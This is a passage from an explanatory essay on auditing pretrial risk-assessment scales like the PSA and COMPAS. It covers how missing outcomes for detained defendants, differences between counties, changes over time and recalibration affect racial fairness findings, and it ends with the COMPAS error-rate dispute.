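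Each range is as wide as the share of cases detained, 31.5 percentage points, so a larger sample would not narrow it. The gap between groups is even less certain. If judges detained 31.5 percent of both Black and white defendants with a given score, each group's failure rate would have a 31.5-point range, and the gap between the two rates would have a 63-point range. Bounds this wide can never establish that a score corresponds to the same failure rate in both groups.

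An assumption about the detained defendants can narrow the range of possible rates. If they were at least as likely to miss court as the released defendants, the overall rate would be at least 14.8 percent. If they were exactly twice as likely, it would be 19.4 percent. But even the first assumption could be wrong for missed court dates, because some people stay in jail because they can't pay bail, and a judge may detain someone as dangerous who would have come to every hearing.

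Released and detained defendants can also be hard to tell apart in the data. DeMichele and colleagues counted a case as detained if it had no release date, so a released person could be counted as detained because a clerk left out the date. They also counted someone who pleaded guilty and went home the same day as released, though that person had no time on pretrial release in which to fail.

The data also included PSA scores for the detained cases, but the paper reports scores only for released cases. It could have reported the share of each group that judges detained at each score, which would have let readers calculate bounds score by score.

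### Release by score and chance alone

If release depends only on the score and chance, missing outcomes do not bias the failure rate at each score. The released people with a score of 4, for example, are a random sample of everyone with a 4. The AUC can still change. Court A from the earlier example released all 1,000 of its defendants and had an AUC of 0.67. Suppose it now releases everyone with a low score, a random half of those with a medium score and a random fifth of those with a high score.

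| Score | Released | Fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Medium | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| High | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All | 690 | 94 | 13.6% |

The rate at each score is the same as before, but the overall rate falls from 18 to 13.6 percent and the AUC from 0.67 to 0.62. Under the usual labels, the scale drops from "good" to "fair" only because the court released fewer people with high scores. If judges follow the score more closely for one group than for another, this effect alone can produce an AUC gap between the groups.

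### How detention can create or hide a gap

Judges don't choose at random whom to detain. In the Virginia county that Hochstedler Webb and colleagues studied, the state's risk instrument recommended detention for 13.0 percent of defendants, but the court detained 52.2 percent, so the recommendations don't explain most of the detentions. The court detained 59.5 percent of Black defendants and 45.0 percent of white defendants.

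Whether these missing outcomes distort an audit depends on how judges decide whom to detain. If they detain people for reasons unrelated to failure, released defendants are still a fair sample of everyone with the same score. If judges use information beyond the score that predicts failure, released defendants will fail less often than detained defendants with the same score would have. If judges use that information differently for two groups, the audit can err in either direction.

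In a hypothetical example, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants have the same score. Half of each group have something worrying in their files that the scale doesn't count, such as a threat to a witness. If released, 45 percent of defendants with a worrying file would fail, as would 15 percent of the rest. Judges detain one in five white defendants with a worrying file and three in five Black defendants with one, and release everyone else. The last column changes only Black defendants' risk, making it a fifth higher, at 54 percent for those with a worrying file and 18 percent for the rest.

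| | White defendants | Black defendants, same risk | Black defendants, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail if judges released all 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) | 360 (36%) |
| Detained | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Released | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| Fail after release | 255 (28.3%) | 165 (23.6%) | 198 (28.3%) |

In the first comparison the two groups are equally risky, but an audit would report that white defendants fail more often than Black defendants with the same score. In the second, Black defendants are riskier by 6 percentage points, but the audit would find no difference. The same errors can arise between men and women if judges are more willing to detain men with worrying files than women with similar files.

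There is some reason to think that this happened in Kentucky. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Slides for an earlier version of the study, set in Kentucky, report that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Judges who depart from a lenient recommendation don't always detain the defendant, and the departures may have been unrelated to real risk. But if they did track risk, judges selected released Black defendants more strictly, which would lower their failure rates. White defendants' higher rate of new arrests at the same NCA score is consistent with this. Black defendants have a higher rate of violent arrests, so stricter selection would mean that the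 real gap in violent arrests is larger than the published one.

To cancel a published gap, the outcomes detained defendants would have had if released must differ between the two groups in the opposite direction. If judges detained the same share of both groups at a given score, the required difference is the published gap multiplied by the released share and divided by the detained share. With Kentucky's overall shares, that is about 2.2 times the published gap.

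| Published gap in Kentucky | Size | Difference among the detained that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests at an NCA score of 3, white above Black | 2.5 points | Black defendants 5.4 points higher |
| Violent arrests at a violence score of 3, Black above white | 0.7 points | White defendants 1.5 points higher |
| Missed court at an FTA score of 1, Black above white | 4.7 points | White defendants 10.2 points higher |

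The gap in new arrests is the most fragile, because the kind of selection Albright's slides suggest would make detained defendants' outcomes differ in the direction needed to cancel it. The gap in missed court dates at the bottom of the FTA scale is much more robust. Judges probably detain fewer people with a score of 1. If they detained only 10 percent, detained white defendants would have to miss court, if released, at a rate 42 percentage points higher than detained Black defendants to cancel the gap.

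*The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, the 2026 paper on rare violence, treats missing outcomes as the strongest objection to its own analysis. One of its replies is that a judge needs to know the chance of violence if a person is released, and that released defendants' arrest rates measure "precisely" this. That is true only for the sort of people judges already release, and the paper concedes that applying the rates more widely requires further assumptions. It also argues that if detained defendants really are far more dangerous, judges are already identifying them without an algorithm, and that if the algorithm can't beat judges where outcomes are visible, there is little reason to trust it where they are not. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone selling a scale, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes for an audit, because judges may be good at spotting dangerous people in one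 group and poor at it in the other. In Kentucky, judges also had the scores when they decided whom to release.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some large courts assign cases to judges by duty schedule, so different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release many more people than others, which lets researchers observe outcomes for defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed.

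*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences in leniency to compare an algorithm with New York City's judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 people and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know the outcomes of everyone released, so they can let the algorithm pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compare failures among the remaining 80 with failures among the strict judge's 80. This method tests whether the algorithm chooses better than a strict judge, but it provides no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

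Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, try to estimate what the failure rate would be if every defendant were released. A hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly all defendants would have about this failure rate among the people she releases. No such judge exists, so they plot each real judge's release rate against the failure rate among the people that judge released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if the failure rate among released defendants is 30 percent for judges who release 70 percent, and 33 percent for judges who release 85 percent, a straight line reaches 36 percent.

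*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) reanalyses the same data without fitting a line. It calculates worst-case bounds on the failure rate for each judge and keeps only the values that fit every judge. For example, if one judge releases 90 percent of defendants and 30 percent of those fail, the failures are 27 percent of that judge's caseload. Anywhere from none to all of the detained 10 percent might have failed if released, so the rate for everyone is between 27 and 37 percent. If another judge releases 80 percent and 40 percent of those fail, the same calculation gives a range of 32 to 52 percent. Both judges see the same mix of defendants, so the true rate must be between 32 and 37 percent.

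The data cover 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. Failure here means a missed court date or a new arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Failed, among those released | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Rate for everyone, worst-case bounds from the totals | 22.9% to 53.2% | 20.6% to 44.1% |
| Rate for everyone, bounds that fit every judge | 32.3% to 43.5% | 28.1% to 39.2% |
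| Rate for everyone, straight-line extrapolation | 40.0% | 33.8% |
| Rate for everyone, flexible (local linear) extrapolation | 43.6% | 34.6% |

Using the differences between judges cuts the width of the bounds roughly in half. Both methods suggest that failure rates among released people are too low for the whole population, and the extrapolations imply that more than half of the detained would have failed. The racial gap is less clear. It is 6 points among released people, and the two extrapolations in the table put it at 6.2 and 9.0 points for everyone. But the bounds range from Black defendants failing 6.9 points less often than white defendants to 15.4 points more often. The extrapolations give a narrower answer only because they assume the shape of a curve where there are no data. With a quadratic curve, Arnold and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 39.4 percent for Black defendants,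 while Kolesár and colleagues, who weighted the judges differently, estimated 42.8 percent.

Arnold and colleagues tested their extrapolation. They replaced actual failures with predicted ones, which they could also calculate for detained people, and checked whether the extrapolated line reached the known average. It came close for both groups, although the 95 percent interval narrowly missed the true figure for white defendants. The test is good evidence that the method handles recorded characteristics, but weaker evidence that it handles things judges notice that aren't in the files.

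Both approaches also assume that a judge affects the outcome only by releasing or detaining the defendant. A judge who releases more people but sends them all to weekly check-ins would violate that assumption. Neither approach requires judges to agree on who is riskiest, and Kolesár and colleagues report that tests often reject such agreement. Some defendants would stay in jail whichever judge they drew, so comparing judges cannot show what those defendants would have done if released.

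A PSA audit needs the failure rate for everyone at each score, in each group. With six scores and two groups, that means twelve separate sets of bounds or extrapolations for each outcome. New York has enough cases and judges to attempt this, but the Virginia county had only 17 judicial officers. Kentucky may have better data. Kolesár and colleagues mention an earlier study by Albright of a programme there that released all defendants who met certain conditions. If researchers scored those defendants, judges' decisions would not affect whose outcomes they saw, at least among the kind of defendant who qualified.

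There is one direct estimate of how much selection distorts a fairness audit, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). They trained an algorithm on the New York data and measured how much more often it recommended release for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to fail. The gap was 7.9 percentage points after correcting for detention, and 1.2 points smaller when calculated from released defendants alone. They conclude that the scope for bias is small in this setting. But using only released defendants missed about 15 percent of the gap in a city that released 73 percent of defendants, and there would be more room for bias in a county that detains half. Their measure also differs from the failure rate at a given score, so it doesn't settle how far selection distorts a test for differential prediction.

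### Reweighting the released

Researchers can make a statistical correction without relying on lenient judges if they know what the judges knew. In the imaginary example above, suppose they can see which files were worrying. Judges released 400 of the 500 white defendants with such files, so each one released should count as 1.25 people. They released 200 of the 500 Black defendants with such files, so each one released should count as 2.5. In the column where risk is the same, the 180 white failures and the 90 Black failures then each become 225. Adding the 75 failures from the other files gives 300 in each group, and the false gap disappears.

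Reweighting works only if the files contain everything that both influenced the judge and predicts failure, and if judges released some people of every kind. If they had detained every Black defendant with a worrying file, there would be nobody in that group to reweight. If they had released only a few, the estimate would depend heavily on a handful of outcomes.

The assumption that the files contain everything the judge considered is usually hard to believe, because judges see and hear things that never reach a database. It is plausible in *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. Judges there made the first release decision from paper files alone, without a hearing, while also deciding whether there was probable cause for the arrest. The researchers obtained those files, so they could see everything the judge had seen. The trial left out people with records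 from other states that Utah's software couldn't read, so its results may not apply to them.

Researchers can also fill in a likely outcome for each detained person. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats these outcomes as indeterminate labels and notes that identifying them takes expertise in the field as well as statistics. An audit that fills in outcomes should report its results under several assumptions about the detained, because no one can tell from the data which is right.

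Correcting for the missing outcomes can improve both risk scales and audits of them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, built new algorithms for New York that make this correction. The new algorithms predicted failure more accurately and eliminated the measured discrimination. The PSA's developers, by contrast, chose its nine factors from the records of people courts had released.

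### When the score changes the outcome

Kentucky's judges had the scores when they made their decisions. If the scores helped courts prevent failures, the scores will look less accurate as a result.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 10 percent of people with a score of 2 and 30 percent of people with a score of 5 would fail without supervision. The court orders supervision for people with a 5, which cuts their failure rate by a third, to 20 percent. An audit would then find that failure rates rise less steeply with the score than they would without supervision. If an official concluded that people with a 5 are not very risky and ended their supervision, their failure rate would return to 30 percent. If the court supervised everyone with a 5 in one group but only half of them in the other, the audit would find failure rates of 20 and 25 percent and report a slope difference, though the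 groups' underlying risks were the same.

This matters less where judges mostly ignore the score, since it then has little effect on the outcome. The evidence on how much judges respond is mixed. Albright found that lenient recommendations raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, apparently because a recommendation shields judges from blame if a release goes badly. But *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* cites a large randomised trial in which giving judges PSA scores had little effect on detention.

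In audits that score old cases, as RTI's did in Fulton, Pierce and Thurston counties, the scores played no part in who was released, and the same is true of the control group in a randomised trial. Neither design shows what detained defendants would have done if released, because judges without scores still detain people. Once a county adopts the scale, its judges may release different people, and the old failure rates won't necessarily describe them.

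A score can also affect a person's later scores. Suppose a 30-year-old with no record, who has an NCA score of 1, stays in jail before trial, pleads guilty to a misdemeanour to get out, and is sentenced to a few weeks. At his next arrest he has 1 point for the conviction and 2 for the sentence, which gives him a score of 3. In Kentucky, the rate of new arrests was 3.9 percent for people who scored 1 and 10.9 percent for people who scored 3. His actual risk may have risen too. DeMichele and colleagues cite studies linking pretrial detention to 6 to 9 percent more crime within a year in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and 22 percent more in Harris County, Texas, though another study found no link in Miami-Dade County.

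*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) simulates this process. In its model, everyone starts with a one-in-two chance of a high-risk classification, and each classification changes that chance. It rises to two in three after one high-risk result and three in four after two, and falls to one in three after one low-risk result. People who start with the same chance end up with different ones, and a bias too small for an audit to detect can grow into a visible difference between groups.

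The size of these effects comes from the model's assumptions rather than PSA data, so the simulation shows only that such drift is possible. A validation that scores each case once couldn't detect it. Researchers would have to follow the same people from one arrest to the next and compare those detained the first time with similar people who were released.

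## What data from one court system can show about another

Counties often borrow their risk scale from elsewhere. In 2015, 46 California counties had pretrial services, and Faddoul and colleagues report that 38 percent of them used Ohio's scale and 36 percent used Virginia's, while four counties used a locally validated one. DeMichele and colleagues give cost as a reason for borrowing. The practice depends on the premise that a favourable audit result will hold later and in other places. DeMichele and colleagues describe Kentucky, where they studied the PSA, as a small rural state with proportionally fewer Black residents than the country as a whole, and say their results apply only to the PSA's performance there.

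### Kentucky and New Jersey

New Jersey began using the PSA statewide in January 2017, when it largely ended money bail. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for 2019 covers people charged in 2018.

| Share with a new offence during release | Kentucky, 2013–14 | New Jersey, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Any offence, NCA score of 1 | 3.9% | 9% |
| Any offence, NCA score of 6 | 26.3% | 53% |
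| Violent offence, no violence flag | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Violent offence, violence flag | 3.0% | 11.3% |

Risk rises steeply with the score in both states, but the rates are much higher in New Jersey. The odds of a new offence there were 2.4 times those in Kentucky at a score of 1 and 3.2 times at a score of 6. New Jersey defendants without the violence flag had new violent charges more often than Kentucky defendants with it.

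Differences in counting probably explain little of the gap in new offences. New Jersey counts any new indictable or disorderly persons charge (roughly, a felony or a misdemeanour) for conduct during release, even if police only issued a summons. The PSA's definition of a new arrest also includes summonses and citations, so the two states' measures are similar if Luminosity, which prepared the Kentucky outcomes, used that definition. If Luminosity counted only arrests that led to jail, Kentucky's rates are too low for this comparison. Violent offences are harder to compare because New Jersey treats simple assault as violent, and DeMichele and colleagues do not list the offences that counted as violent in Kentucky.

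The two studies also cover different people. The Kentucky study covers defendants booked into jail, while New Jersey's researchers scored everyone charged, including the 68 percent who got a summons and never went to jail. Most of those people faced lesser charges, which should have made New Jersey's failure rates lower than Kentucky's, but they were higher. New Jersey also releases more people. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Annual Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for 2021 gives figures that imply a release rate of about 92 percent for people charged in 2020, against 68.5 percent in the Kentucky study. New Jersey's failure rates therefore include some defendants whom a Kentucky judge might have kept in jail.

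Case length may matter more. If everyone with a given score has the same constant chance of a new arrest each month, spending 2.4 times as long on release would raise Kentucky's 3.9 percent to 9 percent, and 2.5 times as long would raise its 26.3 percent to 53 percent. Nearly the same multiple works at both ends of the scale. But the figures would be the same if police caught 2.4 times as many offences per month, or if defendants committed 2.4 times as many. DeMichele and colleagues say that the pretrial window is usually no longer than six to nine months. New Jersey's average was 346 days for 2021, after the pandemic had lengthened cases. Neither figure is an average for the years in the table, so the share of the gap that comes from case length is unknown.

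The mix of charges can also change what a score means. The missed-court and new-arrest scores ignore the current charge, so people accused of shoplifting and robbery get the same scores if their records and ages match. If one of those groups misses court or is rearrested more often, a county's rate at each score depends on how many of each group it books. In summaries by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 26 percent of bookings in Thurston County were for public order offences, compared with 9 percent in neighbouring Pierce County. Researchers built a separate scale for the federal courts partly because only those courts handle immigration charges.

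Missed court dates are even harder to compare because states count them differently. New Jersey reports that defendants charged in 2018 attended 89.9 percent of their court appearances, while Kentucky's figure is the share of cases with at least one missed date, 14.8 percent. These figures don't show which state has better attendance. If absences were independent, 41 percent of New Jersey defendants with five hearings would miss at least one, though the real share is lower because some defendants miss repeatedly.

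RTI's three county studies showed that the PSA's ranking of defendants by risk of new arrest has transferred better than the arrest rates at each score. A county that adopts the PSA therefore has some reason to expect defendants with higher scores to be arrested more often, but very little reason to expect the same rates as in Kentucky.

### Many courts in one state

A statewide audit combines courts that can differ as much as Kentucky and New Jersey do. Suppose that in one state, people with an FTA score of 1 miss court at a rate of 12 percent in the city and 6 percent in the countryside, regardless of race. If 80 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants with that score are in the city, the statewide rate is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8 percent for Black defendants and 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 percent for white defendants. A statewide audit would show that Black defendants'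 odds of missing court were 56 percent higher at the same score, even though there is no racial gap within either area.

Combining courts can also hide a gap. State Y has the same split between city and countryside, but in both places Black defendants miss court at a rate 3 percentage points higher than white defendants do.

| Share who miss court at a score of 1 | State X, Black | State X, white | State Y, Black | State Y, white |
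|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 12% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Countryside | 6% | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Whole state | 10.8% | 7.2% | 10% | 10% |

The right response to a gap depends on its cause. If state X gave judges a separate failure rate for each race, they would see a 10.8 percent chance of missing court for a Black defendant in the countryside, where the true rate is 6 percent, and a 7.2 percent chance for a white defendant in the city, where the true rate is 12 percent. Separate rates for the city and the countryside would be accurate for every defendant.

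In Kentucky, 11.4 percent of Black defendants and 6.7 percent of white defendants with an FTA score of 1 missed court. Under the same hypothetical split, with 80 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants in the city, rates of 13.0 percent in the city and 5.1 percent in the countryside would produce those figures even if the rates did not differ by race within either place. Rates do differ that much between places. At a score of 1, about 23 percent of released people missed court in Pierce County, compared with 9 percent of men and 13 percent of women in Thurston.

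DeMichele and colleagues can't rule this out, because their regressions have no term for the county. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* describes pretrial release practices that vary dramatically among Kentucky counties. The defendants missing from the data because they stayed in jail therefore probably differ from county to county, which is another way for differences between counties to look like differences between races.

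Research on the same state shows that geography can produce an apparent racial effect. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) used more than one million Kentucky cases to study the state's 2011 risk assessment law. The law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once the analysis allowed for different trends in different regions. If courts in mostly white areas change their release practices more than courts in mixed areas, the statewide racial gap changes even if every court treats Black and white defendants alike. Stevenson studied detention rather than failure at a given score, so her result doesn't explain the gap in missed court dates, but it is a reason to check whether such a gap disappears within counties.

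Two findings count against geography as the full explanation. First, the racial gap in Kentucky nearly vanished at FTA scores of 3 and above. Geography could explain this only if, at those scores, the difference between city and countryside also nearly vanished or the two groups were spread more evenly across the state. Second, the same pattern appeared in data from Fulton County alone and from Lucas County alone. Differences between counties can't have caused it there, although differences between courtrooms or neighbourhoods might have.

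The statistical remedy is simple. The regression gets a separate intercept for each county:

logit P(fail) = a(county) + b1(group) + b2(score) + b3(group × score)

The group terms then compare Black and white defendants within the same county. In state X, the 56 percent difference in odds would disappear, and in state Y, the hidden gap would appear. Kentucky has 120 counties, and any county that released only white defendants would contribute nothing to the comparison by race. The model also assumes that the gap is the same size in every county. Letting the gap vary by county removes that assumption but requires many more defendants in each county.

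### Missing groups and repeated people

A single court system can provide evidence only about the groups it has and records. The Kentucky study's racial comparison covers only Black and white defendants, with no separate results for Hispanic defendants. In New Jersey, the courts' figures on charges divide defendants into Black, white and other, while county jails use Black, white and Hispanic. White people made up 51 percent of defendants in the 2020 court figures. In a one-day jail count in October 2021, they were 22.1 percent and Hispanic people were 17.9 percent. Many of those Hispanic inmates were probably counted as white in the court figures, so comparing the two white percentages would greatly exaggerate how rarely white defendants stay in jail.

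Rates also depend on whether a study counts people or cases. Suppose police arrest 100 people. Ninety are never arrested again. The other ten are arrested again while on release, and then once more while the second case is open. The rate of new arrests is 10 percent if researchers follow each person from the first booking, as RTI did in Pierce County. If they count cases, as the Kentucky study does, there are 120 cases, 20 of which ended with a new arrest, and the rate is 16.7 percent. Every new arrest that leads to another release adds a case, so counting cases gives more weight to the people who are rearrested most often. A court that compares its rate per person with a published rate per case will think its defendants are doing better than they are.

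### Results that go out of date

The Kentucky cases came from the first 18 months that the state's courts used the PSA. New Jersey has since tested the scale on each year's defendants, so readers can follow the same score over time. The next table adds figures from the New Jersey Judiciary's *Annual Report to the Governor and the Legislature* for 2020 and its report on 2022 to 2024. The last column shows the share of cases that courts had closed by the end of October in the year after the charge, when the researchers stopped counting.

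| Year of charge | New offence, score of 1 | New offence, score of 6 | New violent offence, no flag | New violent offence, flag | Cases closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9% | 53% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 77.1% |
| 2019 | 9.7% | 61.6% | 5.4% | 12.5% | 66.1% |
| 2020 | 11.7% | 59.8% | 9.1% | 18.1% | 47.7% |
| 2021 | 11.6% | 58.2% | 8.5% | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| 2022 | 13.0% | 58.7% | 8.5% | 15.8% | 53.6% |
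| 2023 | 10.9% | 66.2% | 7.7% | 20.3% | 46.9% |

A judge in 2020 who relied on the 2018 figures would have expected 4.8 percent of unflagged defendants to face a new violent charge, but nearly twice as many did. The scale hadn't changed. The pandemic stopped most jury trials, so cases stayed open longer and people had more time to be charged again, and crime rose nationally. New laws also led the state to erase the records of many dismissed cases and marijuana convictions. The New Jersey Judiciary estimates that this removed about 18,000 defendants' arrest records from the 2020 data, mostly those of lower-risk people, which would raise the failure rate among the rest.

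Court attendance appeared to improve over the same period, from 90.9 percent of appearances for people charged in 2019 to 97.1 percent for those charged in 2020. Remote hearings made attendance easier, but municipal courts had also stopped issuing warrants for missed dates and rescheduled the cases instead. The PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court issues a warrant or responds in a similar way, so a validation in that year would have found fewer failures partly because the courts had changed how they handled missed hearings.

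In their 2018 article *Danger Ahead*, Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued that existing pretrial scales make "zombie predictions" because developers fitted them to data from older bail systems. Reforms such as court reminders and support services may lower the risk of failure, but a scale built on the old data can't reflect that. Judges who rely on it would then overestimate risk and detain people whom the reforms had made safer to release.

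Old failure rates are unreliable, but their age alone doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. In Lucas County, the rate of missed court dates fell from 30 percent in the three years before the PSA to 24 percent in the four years after, and new arrests fell from 20 to 15 percent. Old rates would have overstated risk there, as Koepke and Robinson predicted, although the county had also begun booking fewer people on minor charges and more on serious ones. Cook County, Illinois, raised its release rate for felony defendants from 72 to 81 percent, and about 83 percent of those released still avoided a new arrest. Kentucky's rate of new offences barely changed. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, 11 percent of people released in 2018 had a new charge before trial, compared with 10.6 percent in the re-validation. In New Jersey after 2019, old rates understated risk.

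### Who builds the data

Statisticians distinguish between testing a scale on later cases from the same place and testing it somewhere new. The Kentucky re-validation is mostly a test on later cases, because the PSA's developers had used the state's records to build it. Some people may appear in both sets of records, since three quarters of the released cases involved someone with a prior conviction. Good performance in Kentucky is therefore weaker evidence that the PSA will work in a state that contributed no data.

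The researchers were also less independent of the developers than the phrase "external validation" suggests. The PSA's sponsor paid for the published article. Luminosity, whose staff had led the PSA's development, wrote the original criteria for including cases and worked out each defendant's risk factors. If Luminosity had misread a field in the state's records, such as the length of a past sentence, the mistake could have affected both the development data and the test, and could have made the scale look consistent.

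None of this shows that the Kentucky results are too favourable. DeMichele and colleagues published several findings that the PSA's sponsor can't have welcomed, including differences by race on all three outcomes. But an independent evaluation would have added a second team's reading of the original jail and court records. When another team attempted that kind of check in Lucas County, it couldn't reproduce the first evaluation.

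New Jersey's courts test the instrument they use. In 2026, state legislators asked the New Jersey Judiciary for the PSA's accuracy rate. The Judiciary replied that its internal research team had found the scale accurate because failure rates rose with scores, and it cited the averages for people with the lowest and highest NCA scores. The scale could pass that test in every year of the table above, including years when the failure rates at each score had shifted by several percentage points. A failure rate that rises with the score also doesn't establish that scores mean the same for Black and white defendants, or for men and women. An outside team with access to the same records could publish the failure rate at all six scores, by race, gender and county.

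### Recalibration and its limits

Recalibration keeps the points and the ranking but replaces the failure rate assigned to each score. The simplest method is to multiply the odds at every score by one number, chosen so that the predicted number of failures matches the actual number. In the earlier example of courts A and B, doubling the odds in A's rates raises the prediction for B from 180 failures to the actual 295. Because B's odds were exactly twice A's at every score, this also gives the right rate at each score.

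Real places rarely differ so neatly. Multiplying Kentucky's odds by 2.4 gives New Jersey's 9 percent at an NCA score of 1, but only 46.5 percent at a score of 6, where the actual figure was 53. A second number can stretch or compress the scale:

logit(new rate) = a + b × logit(old rate)

With a = 1.27 and b = 1.12, the equation reproduces both New Jersey figures, but this doesn't test the equation, since two parameters can always fit two points. A test would compare observed new-offence rates at the scores in between with the equation's predictions of about 16, 25, 34 and 43 percent.

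Recalibrating doesn't require much data. A county that released 1,000 people, 200 of whom failed, can estimate its overall failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, though that sample is far too small to compare the AUCs of two groups precisely. But a single set of new rates mostly fits the largest group. If Black and white defendants with the same score fail at different rates within a county, recalibrating for everyone together leaves that difference in place.

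Some places, such as Harding County in New Mexico, are too small even for this. Multilevel models, which cover many sites at once, give such a county an estimate between its own rate and the average. Suppose the average county has a 15 percent rate of missed court dates, and the true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a county released only 20 people and 6 of them missed court, its observed rate is 30 percent. Chance alone gives a rate based on 20 people a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the weight on the county's own rate is 5² / (5² + 8²), or 28 percent, and the estimate is about 19 percent. With 2,000 people and the same 30 percent rate, the weight would be 98 percent and the estimate 29.6 percent.

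These models also estimate how much a group difference varies between places, which matters to a court that has no study of its own. Suppose that, across many counties, Black and white defendants with the same score have equal odds of failing on average, but the logarithm of the odds ratio varies between counties with a standard deviation of 0.25. The true odds ratio would then lie between about 0.61 and 1.63 in 95 percent of counties. Even if the average of 1.0 were very precise, a new county could still have a gap as large as the one found in Kentucky for violent arrests.

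Developers can test how well a scale transfers to new places before they release it. With data from 20 counties, they can build the scale from 19, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each county has been left out once. The spread of the 20 results is a fair guide to how well the scale will predict in a 21st county, provided that county resembles the others. Data from several places help only if the places are varied and each contributes enough cases. One pretrial scale published in 2008 drew on agencies in two states but only 342 defendants in total.

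### Why no scale is validated for good

Repeated testing follows from an argument about medicine in *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* (2023), by Ben Van Calster and colleagues. A model that predicts, for instance, whether a patient has a disease may do well in one hospital and badly in another, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. A good result in one new place is therefore not enough to call a model validated. Van Calster and colleagues still want more validation studies, designed to measure how much performance varies, and they want hospitals to keep monitoring and updating models.

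This argument applies to pretrial scales at least as well as to medical ones, because judges and police help decide what counts as a failure. New Jersey's municipal courts, for example, changed what counted as a failure when they stopped issuing warrants.

Kentucky's 2011 statute requires a "validated" risk assessment, as though validation were a permanent property of the instrument. California's three-year rule is closer to what Van Calster and colleagues recommend, but it lets a county without its own data rely on a study from a "similar" county. Two counties can match in population, racial make-up and crime rate and still differ in how long their cases last or how quickly their judges issue warrants. A county without usable outcome data could at least compare those practices before relying on another county's study, and record its own failure rates from the first day it uses the scale.

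## Error rates, disparate impact and fairness

Even if a county recalibrates its scale so that each score means the same failure rate for Black and white defendants, the scale may still wrongly label more Black defendants high risk. The fifth premise behind a favourable audit is that this is acceptable, because fairness requires only that scores mean the same thing for both groups. Many critics instead judge risk scales by their error rates, and in 2016 the two approaches led to opposite conclusions about the same instrument.

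### The COMPAS dispute

An error rate requires a cut-off that divides people into high and low risk. The false positive rate is the share labelled high risk among people who did not fail. The false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among people who did fail. If 100 people come to every hearing and 15 of them had high scores, the false positive rate is 15 percent. A test for differential prediction instead starts with people who have the same score and counts how many failed.

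*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared COMPAS error rates for Black and white defendants. It used the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and records of who faced new charges within two years. The scale was wrong about equally often for both groups, but in different ways. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had a high-risk score. Among those who did, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low-risk score.

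The company behind COMPAS, now called Equivant, replied that the scale predicted equally well for both groups. According to ProPublica, it also said the error rates had no practical use for people working in criminal justice. That objection has some merit, since a judge knows the score but can't know in advance who will reoffend. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp then ran the four-model regression test on the Broward data and found no meaningful difference between the regression lines for Black and white defendants. They concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

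As DeMichele and colleagues point out, neither side studied pretrial failure, meaning missed court dates or arrests while a case was open. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about how well a scale works before trial, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any scale.

### Why the two standards conflict

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two findings were compatible. Her argument uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled high risk who go on to fail. Suppose a share *p* of a group fails. The scale correctly labels *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly labels (1 − *p*) × FPR of the group, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of wrong to correct high-risk labels must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, and rearranging gives:

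FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. For example, 200 of 1,000 people might fail in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, the scale labels half of the people who fail as high risk, and 40 percent of the people it labels high risk fail. In the first group it correctly labels 100 people and wrongly labels 150 of the 800 who don't fail, or 19 percent. In the second it correctly labels 150 people and wrongly labels 225 of the 700 who don't fail, or 32 percent.

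In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended by this measure, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable for a scale whose scores meant the same thing in both groups. Such a scale can have equal error rates only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or its predictions are perfect.

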